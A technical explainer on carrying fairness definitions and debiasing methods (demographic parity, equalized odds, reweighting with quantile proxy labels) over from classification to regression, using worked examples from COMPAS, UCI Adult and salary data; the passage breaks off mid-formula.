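# Adapting Fairness Debiasing Methods from Classification to Regression

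## What fair classification methods assume, and what changes when the target is a number

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how predictive models treat different demographic groups. Lenders, employers, insurers and courts use such models to help make decisions about people, and a model fitted to past records can reproduce the inequalities in those records. Protected attributes are characteristics on which a prediction should not unfairly depend, such as gender, race or age, and whose values divide people into groups. Group fairness means judging a model by comparing statistics across these groups, such as its error rates for women and for men. Debiasing methods are techniques for reducing the differences in these statistics between groups.

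Deleting the protected attribute from the data does little to make a model fair, because other features usually carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these redundant encodings. A browsing history, for example, contains many weak signals of gender that together predict it well.

Researchers built most debiasing methods for classification, where a model picks a category, such as approve or refuse, happy or sad, or nurse or surgeon. In regression, the target is continuous, so the model predicts a number. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) wrote that fairness in regression had received less attention. In *FairReweighing*, Xi and Yu (2025) still found no consensus on how to define it.

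Neural networks handle classification and regression in much the same way. The network turns its input (a Facebook post, say) into a vector of numbers h, the representation, and a final layer turns h into a prediction. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained only small layers on top of representations from a pretrained language model, which they left unchanged. For regression, the final layer can be a single weighted sum, ŷ = w·h + b. For classification, it computes one such sum per category and picks the largest. An engineer can therefore convert a classifier into a regression model by swapping the last layer and the measure of error. The fairness methods are harder to convert because of the definitions of fairness they rely on.

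### Three definitions for a yes-or-no decision

Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the protected attribute, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the US news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of "yes" and checked which defendants in Broward County, Florida, had a new arrest within two years.

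| Group and true outcome | Predicted no (score 1–4) | Predicted yes (score 5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with a true "yes" for whom the model predicts "yes". It is 72% (1,369/1,901) for Black defendants and 52% (505/966) for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people with a true "no" for whom the model predicts "yes". It is 45% (805/1,795) for Black defendants and 23% (349/1,488) for white defendants.

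*Demographic parity* holds when the prediction is independent of the protected attribute, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. The model here violates demographic parity because it predicts "yes" for 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants.

*Equalized odds*, also called separation, holds when Ŷ is independent of A given Y. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that true positive rates are equal across groups and so are false positive rates, and COMPAS satisfies neither condition.

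*Equal opportunity* is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues meant it for cases where "yes" is the outcome people want, such as repaying a loan. In the COMPAS data "yes" means the defendant reoffended, so the coding has to be reversed. The true positive rate is then the share who received low scores among defendants who did not reoffend, which is 990/1,795 (55%) for one group and 1,139/1,488 (77%) for the other.

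ProPublica's data contain a processing error that affects the two-year reoffending rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the true rate at 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's dataset, but finds little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The totals in the table are therefore less trustworthy than the error rates.

The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds matters as much for regression as for classification. Hardt and colleagues objected that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to well-qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They also objected that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcomes differ between groups. Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y), but it requires trusting the recorded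 outcomes. Xi and Yu, who also prefer equalized odds, assume that the training labels are accurate and fair, and leave it to domain experts to check. This is a big assumption when the target is pay, because if an employer has underpaid women for years, a model that reproduces every salary exactly still satisfies equalized odds.

### The repeated-value problem

To compute a true or false positive rate, an auditor takes the people in a group who share a true outcome and calculates the fraction who received a positive prediction. Suppose instead that the target is annual salary, recorded to the dollar, for a thousand women and a thousand men. Checking equalized odds at a salary of $41,237 requires both women and men who earn exactly that amount. If the data include one such woman and no such man, any rate for the women is either 0 or 1, and the rate for the men is undefined because there is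 no one to count. The same problem occurs at nearly every other salary in the data.

Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds for outcomes of any kind, including continuous ones. But it is hard to estimate when the target is a number because, as Berk and colleagues put it, "each true label may be seen only once". A larger sample doesn't solve this for a truly continuous target, because any exact value has probability zero.

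Debiasing methods that rely on the same counts fail along with the audit. One popular method weights each training example in inverse proportion to the number of people with the same protected attribute and true class, so that rare combinations count for more. If every combination of group and salary occurs only once, all the weights are equal and the method has no effect.

The severity of this problem depends on how often the target's values repeat. Salaries rarely repeat. An average of two whole-number marks from 1 to 9 can take only seventeen values, so repeats will be common, but an auditor may still find very few people from one group at the highest and lowest values.

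Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't involve true outcomes. An auditor can pool everyone in each group and compare the groups' whole distributions of predictions. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) write the condition as P(Ŷ ≥ z | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≥ z) for every group a and every threshold z. This is much stricter than the yes-or-no version, which needs only one equation per group, but an auditor can estimate it from ordinary samples. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) still compares whole prediction distributions across groups. Continuous versions of equalized odds and equal opportunity take more work.

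There is a second, smaller break. A classifier is right or wrong about each person, whereas a regression model that predicts 41,000 dollars for someone on 41,237 has missed and yet done well. "True positive" has no direct counterpart here, and one needs a measure of how far off the predictions are. Three are common:

- Mean squared error is the average of (ŷ − y)² over all people, so one large miss costs more than several small ones.
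- Mean absolute error is the average of |ŷ − y|, which weights each miss in proportion to its size and stays in the units of the target.
- Pearson correlation is the covariance of predictions and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for points on a rising straight line.

Correlation and the two error measures can lead to different conclusions about fairness. If a model predicts every woman's salary exactly 5,000 dollars too low and every man's salary correctly, the correlation is 1 in both groups, but both error measures differ between the groups.

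### What a cutoff throws away

Many practical applications predict numbers. Agarwal and colleagues mention first-year college grades and success on the job, and Xi and Yu mention loan sizes and insurance prices. Health systems predict patients' future costs to choose whom to enrol in extra care. Berk and colleagues worked with the length of prison sentences, and Han and colleagues worked with ratings of the emotional tone of Facebook posts.

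Classification methods can be used unchanged if a cutoff first turns such a number into a yes-or-no decision. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners tend to resist tools that recommend a decision outright, because these limit their autonomy, and are happier with a score they can weigh themselves. The cutoff also discards information that bears on fairness.

The clearest evidence comes from UCI Adult, an extract from a 1994 US census survey that *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes as the most used dataset in fair machine learning. Its target is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the original survey, recovered the actual incomes and tried cutoffs from $6,000 to $70,000. The usual $50,000 cutoff is high, at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.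 Because most people in the latter two groups fall below it, a model can be accurate for them by predicting "no" nearly every time. A standard logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women.

Ding and colleagues then applied three debiasing methods at each cutoff. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy far more with the cutoff near 25,000 dollars, close to the median income, than with it near 50,000. More than 300 fairness papers had used the dataset by then, so a good deal of what the field believes about how much accuracy is lost to fairness may reflect one arbitrary income cutoff. Any cutoff also erases the differences between people on the same side of it. With the cutoff at 50,000 dollars, a person earning 51,000 and a person earning 500,000 get the same label.

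Splitting the *prediction* at a threshold causes similar problems. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires employers to have hiring software audited every year. If the software scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group.

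Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed how much this can miss. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves centred on 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1 whatever the spreads. But about 8% of the group with the wider spread scores above 70, and almost nobody in the other group does, so an employer who interviews only the top scorers will see hardly anyone from the narrower group.

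They also examined real scores from ten models for 77,460 job candidates, by gender and by ethnicity, giving twenty cases. They used the four-fifths rule, a US convention under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. In three cases, the recruitment company's own cutoff of 50 out of 100 broke the rule, but the median test showed no problem. An auditor who saw only the median figures could not have identified those three cases.

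COMPAS shows the same sensitivity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as "yes", the false positive rate fell from 45% to 16% for one group and from 23% to 5% for the other. The gap between the groups roughly halved in percentage points, but the ratio of their rates rose from about two to about three.

Working with the number itself avoids this. Agarwal and colleagues observe that if a score satisfies demographic parity, so does every decision made by applying one cutoff to everybody. Hardt and colleagues make the same point for equalized odds. But a score that is fair at one cutoff can be badly unfair at another.

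### Before, during or after training

Debiasing methods can be applied at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by dropping or reweighting records. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a penalty or a constraint. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs. It requires no retraining, but it may require the protected attribute at prediction time, as when Hardt and colleagues set separate cutoffs for each group. Among 341 publications on classifiers, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counts 212 that used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one.

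For regression, how a method uses the target matters more, and methods fall into three families on this basis. Group-based methods equalise either the weight of training examples or the size of the model's errors across groups. Adversarial methods train a second model, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the representation, while training the main model to make that prediction fail. Linear projection methods take a representation that the network has already learned and remove the directions from which a linear model could predict the protected attribute.

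Many group-based methods sort people by true class as well as by group, so the repeated-value problem affects them directly. Standard adversarial and projection methods do not use the target when they remove the protected attribute, so, as Han and colleagues note, they extend naturally to regression. But because they ignore the target, they cannot enforce equal opportunity, which is a condition on people who share a true outcome.

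## Defining equal opportunity for a continuous target

In regression, demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. That means the cumulative distribution function F_a(z), the share of group a with a prediction of at most z, must be the same for every group at every z. Meeting this requirement can substantially reduce accuracy.

### The price of full demographic parity

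Suppose an employer has the most accurate possible predictor of salaries and wants to change it as little as possible, in squared error, to achieve demographic parity. The best change matches people by their rank within their own group. For example, a woman at the 80th percentile of women's predictions and a man at the 80th percentile of men's both get the average of their two original predictions, weighted by group size. A formula in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* implies that the mean squared error rises by r₁r₂ times the average squared gap between the two groups' original predictions at equal ranks, where r₁ and r₂ are the groups' shares of the population.

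Suppose two equally large groups have predicted salaries that differ by $10,000 at every rank. Closing the gap moves every prediction by $5,000, up in the lower group and down in the higher one. If the root mean squared error was $10,000, it rises to about $11,200. With a gap of $20,000, it would rise to about $14,100.

Enforcing parity in binary classification changes the decision for only some people, but in regression it can change nearly everyone's prediction, including in parts of the scale that raised no concern. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, point out that real rules tend to check only a few points in the distribution. European Union and British pay-gap rules require medians and quartiles, and US lending audits compare approval rates at the lender's own cutoffs. They therefore require parity only at chosen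 thresholds z₁, …, z_M, where each group must have a prescribed share of predictions at or below the threshold: F_a(z_m) = ℓ_m.

Their method starts from an ordinary trained model. For each group and each threshold, it sets a positive or negative penalty for predictions at or below that threshold. It then replaces each prediction with the value that minimises the squared distance from the original prediction plus the penalties. A prediction far from every threshold stays where it is, because crossing would add more in squared distance than it would save in penalties, while one close enough to a threshold moves just across it. On data about crime in 1,994 US communities, this narrowed the gaps around the chosen thresholds and typically reduced accuracy less than matching the whole distributions did. But predictions can bunch up at the thresholds, and Charpentier and colleagues warn that a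 poor choice of thresholds may hide disparities elsewhere.

A hospital that gives intensive monitoring to high-risk patients cares about everybody above the critical risk level, and hardly at all about how the model orders healthy people. For such cases, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require predictions to have the same distribution across groups only above a threshold α, with the same share p of each group at or below it. As long as α is not too high, the best predictor gives the top 1 − p of each group the rank-by-rank averages from full parity. Everyone else keeps their original prediction, capped at α.

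One can also keep the whole distribution in view and tolerate some difference. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* limits the gap between groups at equal ranks to a tolerance ε, and the result depends a good deal on how one measures the gap. Say it is $2,000 among the lowest-paid and $20,000 among the highest-paid:

- A limit of $5,000 on the largest gap leaves the $2,000 alone and cuts the $20,000 to $5,000.
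- A limit on the root mean squared gap shrinks both by the same percentage.
- A limit on the average gap subtracts the same amount from both. If that amount is $3,000, the low-paid gap disappears and the high-paid gap is still $17,000.

These adjustments all use a person's group at prediction time, which regulation may forbid.

*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2019) sets a much weaker requirement than equal distributions of predictions. Under its pairwise version of demographic parity, if one person is drawn at random from each of two groups, either is equally likely to have the higher prediction. Equal distributions guarantee this, but so do two bell curves with the same centre and very different spreads, which is the situation where New York's median test failed.

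### What replaces the true positive rate

For a continuous target, equalized odds means that, for every true value y, people with that value have the same distribution of predictions in every group. Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity only for binary predictors. The most literal extension to a continuous target would require the distributions to match only at favourable values of y, such as salaries above some level.

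Since hardly anyone shares an exact value of y, researchers have replaced this condition with ones that they can estimate:

| Substitute | Condition for fairness |
|---|---|
| Threshold t | P(Ŷ ≥ t, given Y ≥ t and A = a) is equal for all groups a |
| Target bins | P(Ŷ ≤ z, given Y in bin k and A = a) is equal for all groups a, at every z and k |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | P(Ŷᵢ > Ŷⱼ, given Yᵢ > Yⱼ, with i from group a and j from group b) is equal for all a ≠ b |
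| Density ratio | p(Ŷ, given Y and A = 1) / p(Ŷ, given Y and A = 0) = 1 |
| Conditional mutual information | The average of log[P(A, given Y and Ŷ) / P(A, given Y)] is 0 |
| Maximal correlation | Among people with the same Y, no function of Ŷ correlates with any function of A |

Thresholds, bins and pairs avoid the repeated-value problem by comparing people whose true values are merely similar, or merely in a certain order. This goes wrong when the groups' true values have different distributions. Suppose a company pays three salaries:

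| True salary | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $52,000 | 40% | 10% |
| $80,000 | 10% | 40% |

A model predicts each person's true salary plus a random error, drawn for everyone from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of $5,000. The prediction is independent of sex given true salary, so equalized odds holds exactly.

With a threshold of $50,000, the true positive rate is 72% for women and 93% for men. Most of the women above the threshold earn $52,000, so a small error can push their prediction below it, whereas most of the men above it earn at least $30,000 more than the threshold. A bin for "over $50,000" has the same problem, with an average prediction of $57,600 for the women in it and $74,400 for the men. Narrower bins would reduce the gap but leave fewer people in each, and debiasing methods that train on bins face the same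 tradeoff. Pairwise accuracy also differs by group. The model ranks a woman and a man correctly 78% of the time when the woman earns more and 97% of the time when the man does.

Whether these are false alarms depends on how the employer uses the predictions. If promotion depends on the $50,000 threshold, then women who deserve promotion miss out more often than men who deserve it, and the true positive rates reflect a real harm. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee that a fair score stays fair after any cutoff holds only when one conditions on the original salary, so it no longer applies once the salary is also cut in two. Thresholding the salary therefore gives a different definition of fairness, which shouldn't be treated as a rough estimate of equalized odds.

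Pairwise accuracy has a large practical advantage because it doesn't require any two people to have equal salaries, and a thousand women and a thousand men give a million pairs to compare. It also works for a continuous protected attribute such as age, by comparing accuracy on pairs in which the older person has the higher target with accuracy on pairs in which the younger person does. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the distinction between equal opportunity and equalized odds disappears here, since a correctly ranked pair is a true positive from one side and a true negative from the other. But ranking accuracy depends only on order, so halving everyone's predicted salary would not change it.

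### Guessing the group from the prediction

Another shortcut is to compare only the groups' average predictions at each true value. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) object in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* that this misses differences in spread. If a model's errors average zero for both groups but are much larger for one, the average predictions match, yet people in that group still fare worse.

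Steinberg and colleagues get at the whole distribution by turning the question around. It is hard to estimate the distribution of predictions at every salary, but easy to train a classifier that guesses a person's group. They train one classifier to guess it from the true target alone and another to guess it from the target and the prediction together. If the prediction makes the guess any better, the model violates equalized odds. Bayes' theorem turns the two classifiers' outputs into the density ratio:

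p(Ŷ | Y, A=1) / p(Ŷ | Y, A=0) = [P(A=1 | Y, Ŷ) / P(A=0 | Y, Ŷ)] × [P(A=0 | Y) / P(A=1 | Y)]

The same classifiers give an estimate of the conditional mutual information, which is the amount of information that the prediction carries about the group beyond what the true target already carries:

I(Ŷ; A | Y) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ log [P(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / P(aᵢ | yᵢ)]

Dividing this by the uncertainty about the group that remains once Y is known gives a scale from 0 (fair) to 1 (the target and the prediction together determine the group completely). In simulations with 1,000 people, the estimate was −0.006 for a fair predictor, 0.89 when one group's predictions had a different average, and 0.32 when they had a different spread. The negative value is due to estimation error.

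In theory, conditional mutual information is the best of the substitutes. Xu (2026) explains in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* that it is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, and proves that a small value I limits every other form of dependence. For any function of the prediction and any function of the protected attribute whose absolute values are at most 1, the covariance given Y has an average absolute value of at most √(2I).

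The weakness of this approach is that it depends on good classifiers. A poor classifier misses information about a person's group that the prediction contains, so it makes an unfair model look fair. Steinberg and colleagues concede that cross-validation has trouble distinguishing this failure from a case where the prediction contains no such information. The density ratio is especially fragile because it divides by a probability that may be close to zero, so one person whose group the classifier is nearly sure of can dominate the average.

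Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested how much the choice of classifier affects density-ratio fairness scores. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets (law school grades, crime rates and insurance costs) and scored each model's fairness using different classifiers. Three classifiers closely related to logistic regression produced almost identical rankings of the 22 models on equalized odds, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. The correlations between rankings from ordinary logistic regression and a more flexible version with a Gaussian kernel were 0.89 for law school, 0.12 for crime and −0.40 for insurance. With a polynomial kernel, they were 0.39, −0.07 and −0.02. An auditor using this measure to choose the fairer of two models could therefore reach a different answer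 depending on the classifier.

That experiment covered only density ratios. Mutual information uses the same classifiers but takes logarithms, which reduces the effect of extreme values. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (2020) compared several approximations with precise values in 100 simulated scenarios and found a fast one about as good as the slower ones. Those scenarios used normal distributions, which suit simple estimators, so the approximations could still be less accurate on real data. For a continuous protected attribute such as age, Xi and Yu replace the classifiers with regression models that output a probability distribution.

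### Maximal correlation

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, take a different route, which treats continuous targets and continuous protected attributes alike. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If A is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the prediction is A², their correlation is zero, even though A fully determines the prediction. The maximal correlation, also known as the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, is the largest Pearson correlation that one can reach by transforming both variables first:

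HGR(U, V) = sup over f, g of corr(f(U), g(V))

In the example, squaring A gives a correlation of 1. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) notes that the coefficient is zero if and only if the variables are independent, whereas Pearson correlation can also be zero for dependent variables. Equalized odds requires computing the coefficient among people with the same Y.

It is impossible to search all possible functions, and doing so on a finite sample would give a misleading estimate. If every prediction occurs only once, some function of the predictions will reproduce any pattern in A perfectly, so the estimate will be 1 even for the fairest model. Every practical version therefore restricts the functions or smooths the data. Mary and colleagues penalise an upper bound on the coefficient that they can estimate from small batches of training examples, which makes it usable with neural networks.

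None of this is necessary when the two variables are jointly normal (Gaussian). Their maximal correlation is then the absolute value of their Pearson correlation, as *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) notes, so zero covariance is enough to guarantee independence.

### A Gaussian example, and how it breaks

Let A, E₁ and E₂ be independent standard normal variables. A is the protected attribute (standardised age, say), X = A + E₁ is a feature the model can use, and Y = X + E₂ is the target. The most accurate predictor is X. Its mean squared error is 1, the variance of E₂, because nothing in the data predicts E₂.

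For jointly normal variables, the covariance of the prediction and the protected attribute given the target is

Cov(Ŷ, A | Y) = Cov(Ŷ, A) − Cov(Ŷ, Y) · Cov(A, Y) / Var(Y)

Here Var(Y) = 3 and Cov(A, Y) = 1. For Ŷ = X, the formula gives 1 − (2 × 1)/3 = 1/3, so X violates equalized odds. Among people with the same true outcome, the older ones tend to get higher predictions.

The predictor Ŷ = X − A/2, which equals A/2 + E₁, satisfies equalized odds. Its covariance with A is 1/2 and its covariance with Y is 3/2, so the formula gives a conditional covariance with A given Y of 1/2 − (3/2 × 1)/3 = 0. Because all the variables are jointly normal, this means Ŷ and A are independent given Y. Subtracting half of A works because the sum A + E₁ + E₂ is fixed among people with the same Y, so a higher A goes with a lower E₁ on average, and the A/2 left in the predictor exactly offsets this.

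Satisfying equalized odds adds fairly little error here. The predictor X − A/2 has a mean squared error of 1.25, and multiplying it by 1.2 lowers the error to 1.2 while preserving equalized odds. Demographic parity would require removing A completely, which leaves X − A = E₁ and an error of 2.

Suppose next that E₁ takes the values +1 and −1 with equal probability instead of being normal. Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 1, so the numbers in the formula don't change and it still gives 0 for X − A/2. But equalized odds fails badly. The predictor is now A/2 ± 1, so it is always +1 or −1 when A = 0 and always 1.5 or −0.5 when A = 1, whatever the true outcome. Among people with Y = 0 and A = a, the average prediction is a/2 − tanh(a), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This average is 0 at a = 0, −0.26 at a = 1 and +0.50 at a = 3.

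The formula misses this because it adjusts for Y only linearly. Across the whole population, predictions that are too high for a given A cancel out those that are too low. A linear adjustment is complete under a normal distribution, but usually not under others.

### When equalized odds is out of reach

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that under certain conditions every linear predictor αA + βX with β ≠ 0 violates equalized odds. In their setting, X = qA + E_X and Y = cX + dH + E_Y, where H = bA + E_H is a variable missing from the dataset, and A and the noise terms are independent. They assume that X affects Y, that Y depends on A, and that the noise has smooth densities that are positive everywhere. The result holds if either E_X or the combined noise in the target, E = E_Y + dE_H, is non-Gaussian.

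The theorem does not strictly apply to the plus-or-minus-one variable, because that variable has no density. But replacing each of the two values with a narrow bell curve centered on it satisfies the assumptions, and then no linear predictor that uses X can be fair.

Real data are never exactly Gaussian, so the theorem rules out exact equalized odds for practically every linear model of this form. But the theorem concerns only perfect fairness. Tang and Zhang acknowledge that they have no lower bound on the remaining violation, and X − A/2 may be very nearly fair if E₁ is close to normal.

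For non-linear predictors, they show that a deterministic predictor f(A, X), which always returns the same output for the same input, satisfies equalized odds if and only if the distribution of f(a, X) among people with A = a and Y = y is the same for all a, at every y. This is close to a restatement of the definition, but it shows why equalized odds is much harder to achieve than demographic parity. The rank-by-rank adjustment for demographic parity has to line up only one distribution per group, whereas equalized odds requires a single function to line up the groups' distributions at every true salary simultaneously, and there is generally no reason why it should be able to.

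If X is independent of A given Y, any predictor that uses only X satisfies equalized odds. Xu shows that, provided the groups' true outcomes overlap, no predictor that satisfies equalized odds can then carry more information about Y than the best predictor that uses only X. If using A as well would improve the prediction, one has to give up either that improvement or exact fairness.

### Randomised predictions

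Tang and Zhang's solution is to add randomness to the predictor, so the same applicant may get different predictions on different days. They prove that a randomised predictor can satisfy equalized odds when A, X and Y are continuous, Y depends on A, and Y depends on X both overall and given A. The proof also assumes that the joint distribution of the three variables is known and that its conditional densities are finite. These conditions are mild, except that the joint distribution is never known in practice. The theorem guarantees only that the predictor depends on A and X in some way, not that it predicts Y well.

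In their experiments, the randomness comes from Gaussian noise fed to a neural network as an extra input, and training penalises both prediction error and the prediction's dependence on A given Y. On simulated non-Gaussian data, a statistical test detected dependence almost every time for networks without the noise input. It often detected none for networks with the noise input, as long as the test set was not too large compared with the 200 training examples. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because noise also makes a real dependence harder to detect. Noise also doesn't help unless the model can shape it. When Tang and Zhang added independent noise to a linear model of crime rates, fairness did not improve.

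It also matters whether the user sees the randomness. Xu proves that the best trade-offs between information about Y and violation of equalized odds can be achieved, or approached arbitrarily closely, by choosing at random between at most two deterministic predictors, possibly with unequal probabilities. But in Xu's setting, the user sees which predictor was chosen along with its prediction. The mixture's violation is then the weighted average of the two predictors' violations, so it is zero only if both predictors satisfy equalized odds. When no deterministic predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly, a randomized one can do so only if the randomness is hidden from the user.

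Randomising has costs that fall on individuals. Two applicants with identical records can get different loan sizes, and one of them will want to know why. It also costs accuracy. If m(X, A) is the average of the randomised prediction Ỹ for given inputs, then

E[(Y − Ỹ)²] = E[(Y − m(X, A))²] + E[Var(Ỹ | X, A)]

so the noise adds its whole variance to the mean squared error. Anyone who runs the model many times and averages the results gets a more accurate prediction, and in doing so gets back a deterministic and generally unfair one. Tang and Zhang warn of this kind of misuse, and suggest that high-stakes decisions need definitions of fairness that look at individuals and not only at groups.

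### When the target is itself unfair

Equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct, which Tang and Zhang say makes sense only if the record is unbiased. Their example is a music school that selects violinists. Equalized odds tests whether a model is fair relative to the admission committee's past judgements, not whether those judgements were reasonable.

A model can violate equalized odds by correcting for past underpayment. Suppose an employer has paid every man what his work merits and every woman $5,000 less, and a model predicts what each person's work merits. It predicts $50,000 for a man paid $50,000 and $55,000 for a woman paid $50,000. Its predictions differ by sex among people with the same recorded salary, so it violates equalized odds. A debiasing method that enforced equalized odds would push the predictions towards the discriminatory salaries.

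This can happen even when the record is unbiased. In the Gaussian example, let X be the true quality of someone's work and let Y be an appraisal that adds random error, equally for all ages. X then measures quality perfectly but fails equalized odds, with a covariance of 1/3. Older people do better work on average in this example, so an older person with a middling appraisal is more likely than a younger one to have been rated too low by chance. X corrects for that error, but under equalized odds the correction counts as discrimination.

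Data on Y, Ŷ and A alone cannot show which situation applies. Hardt and colleagues prove that causal explanations we would intuitively judge differently on fairness can produce exactly the same joint distribution of these variables. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how the target came about. For example, a new arrest, the target in the COMPAS data, depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant does. The concern is greatest when the target is somebody's decision or opinion, such as a salary, an arrest or a performance rating, and the people who made it may have judged the groups by different standards.

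If the labels are untrustworthy in this way, demographic parity has the advantage of not using them, though there are other objections to it. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest a compromise for labels that are reliable within groups but not between them. For example, jazz lovers might give every jazz record four or five stars, while classical critics use the whole scale. One can then require the model to rank jazz records against each other as accurately as it ranks classical records against each other, and ignore comparisons between the genres. This also works in the example of the underpaid women, because subtracting $5,000 from every woman's salary does not change the order of the women's salaries. But for the same reason, a model that subtracted another $5,000 from its predictions for women would also meet the requirement.

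## Sorting targets into bins and reweighting the groups

The simplest way to avoid the repeated-value problem is to sort the targets into a few bins and treat each bin as a class. Each combination of group and class then has enough people for debiasing methods that rely on those counts.

### Quantile proxy labels

Han and colleagues used bins of this kind to run classification methods on a text regression task. Their procedure has four steps:

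1. Rank the training examples by their targets and cut the ranking into bins of equal size, typically four (quartiles) or ten (deciles).
2. Give each example a proxy label ỹ, the number of its bin.
3. Use the proxy label wherever a debiasing method needs a class, for instance to count the women in the top quartile.
4. Train the model on the original target y, and compute the loss from y and the prediction.

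Because of the last step, the model still does regression, and the loss still distinguishes between salaries in the same quartile. The bins only determine which examples the debiasing method groups together.

Take 500 women and 500 men whose salaries fall into quartiles like this:

| Quartile | Women | Men | Weight per woman | Weight per man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 75 | 175 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
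| Second | 100 | 150 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Third | 125 | 125 | 1 | 1 |
| Top | 200 | 50 | 0.625 | 2.5 |

A model trained on the raw data will learn that anything more common among women predicts high pay. Reweighting removes this association by giving each person the weight P(a)P(ỹ)/P(a, ỹ). The numerator is the share of people who would be in that group and quartile if the two were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. For women in the top quartile, the weight is 0.5 × 0.25/0.2 = 0.625, and for men it is 0.5 × 0.25/0.05 = 2.5. The 200 women then count as 125 people, and so do the 50 men. Training minimises the weighted squared error, (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)².

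The weights make the fit noisier because they give a few men a large influence. The 250 people in the top quartile carry about as much information as 160 equally weighted people, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

Downsampling achieves the same balance by deleting examples at random. Getting equal numbers of women and men in every quartile, while keeping the quartiles equal in size, requires cutting all eight cells to the size of the smallest, which has 50 men. Only 400 of the 1,000 people remain. If the top quartile had only five men, 40 people would remain, and if it had none, the training set would be empty.

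Han and colleagues ran into this problem with Facebook posts. Predictions from a model trained on downsampled data had zero correlation with the true ratings, which they attribute to very uneven cell sizes. But men wrote 51% of the posts and women 49%, so equal-sized bins would give very uneven cells only if gender almost determined the rating. The bins may have been far from equal, which can happen when many posts share a rating, or the training may have failed for another reason.

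### Balancing the bins as well

A common alternative is to weight each example by 1/P(a, ỹ). Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, call this joint balance because it weights all classes equally and all groups equally.

With quantile bins, the classes are already equal in size. In the salary example, joint balance gives women in the top quartile a weight of 5 and men a weight of 20. These weights, like those in every other cell, are eight times the earlier ones, so the same model minimises the loss. The two schemes lead to different models only if the groups or the bins are unequal in size.

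Fixed salary bands can produce bins of very unequal size. Suppose half the people in a dataset are men, and 16 women and 4 men earn over $200,000. Weighting each person by P(a)P(ỹ)/P(a, ỹ) makes the four men count as ten people. Under joint balance, the four men get the same total weight as all the men in the most crowded band.

Evidence from classification suggests that this can reduce accuracy a lot. Han, Baldwin and Cohn trained models to predict which of 28 professions a biography describes. The training data include 88 female rappers and 42,130 male professors, and joint balance gives these two cells the same total weight. Joint balance cut the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men from 16.0 to 7.4 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.7%. Balancing women and men within each profession, without changing the professions' total weights, gave a gap of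 9.7 points and an accuracy of 79.4%.

### What balance does and doesn't guarantee

Balancing is more closely tied to equal opportunity in classification than in regression. Han, Baldwin and Cohn point out that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, tracks the logarithm of the true positive rate when computed within a single class and group. Weighting the groups equally within a class therefore gives their true positive rates equal weight in training.

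With proxy labels and squared error, the reweighted loss becomes

L = Σ_b P(b) Σ_a P(a) · MSE(a, b)

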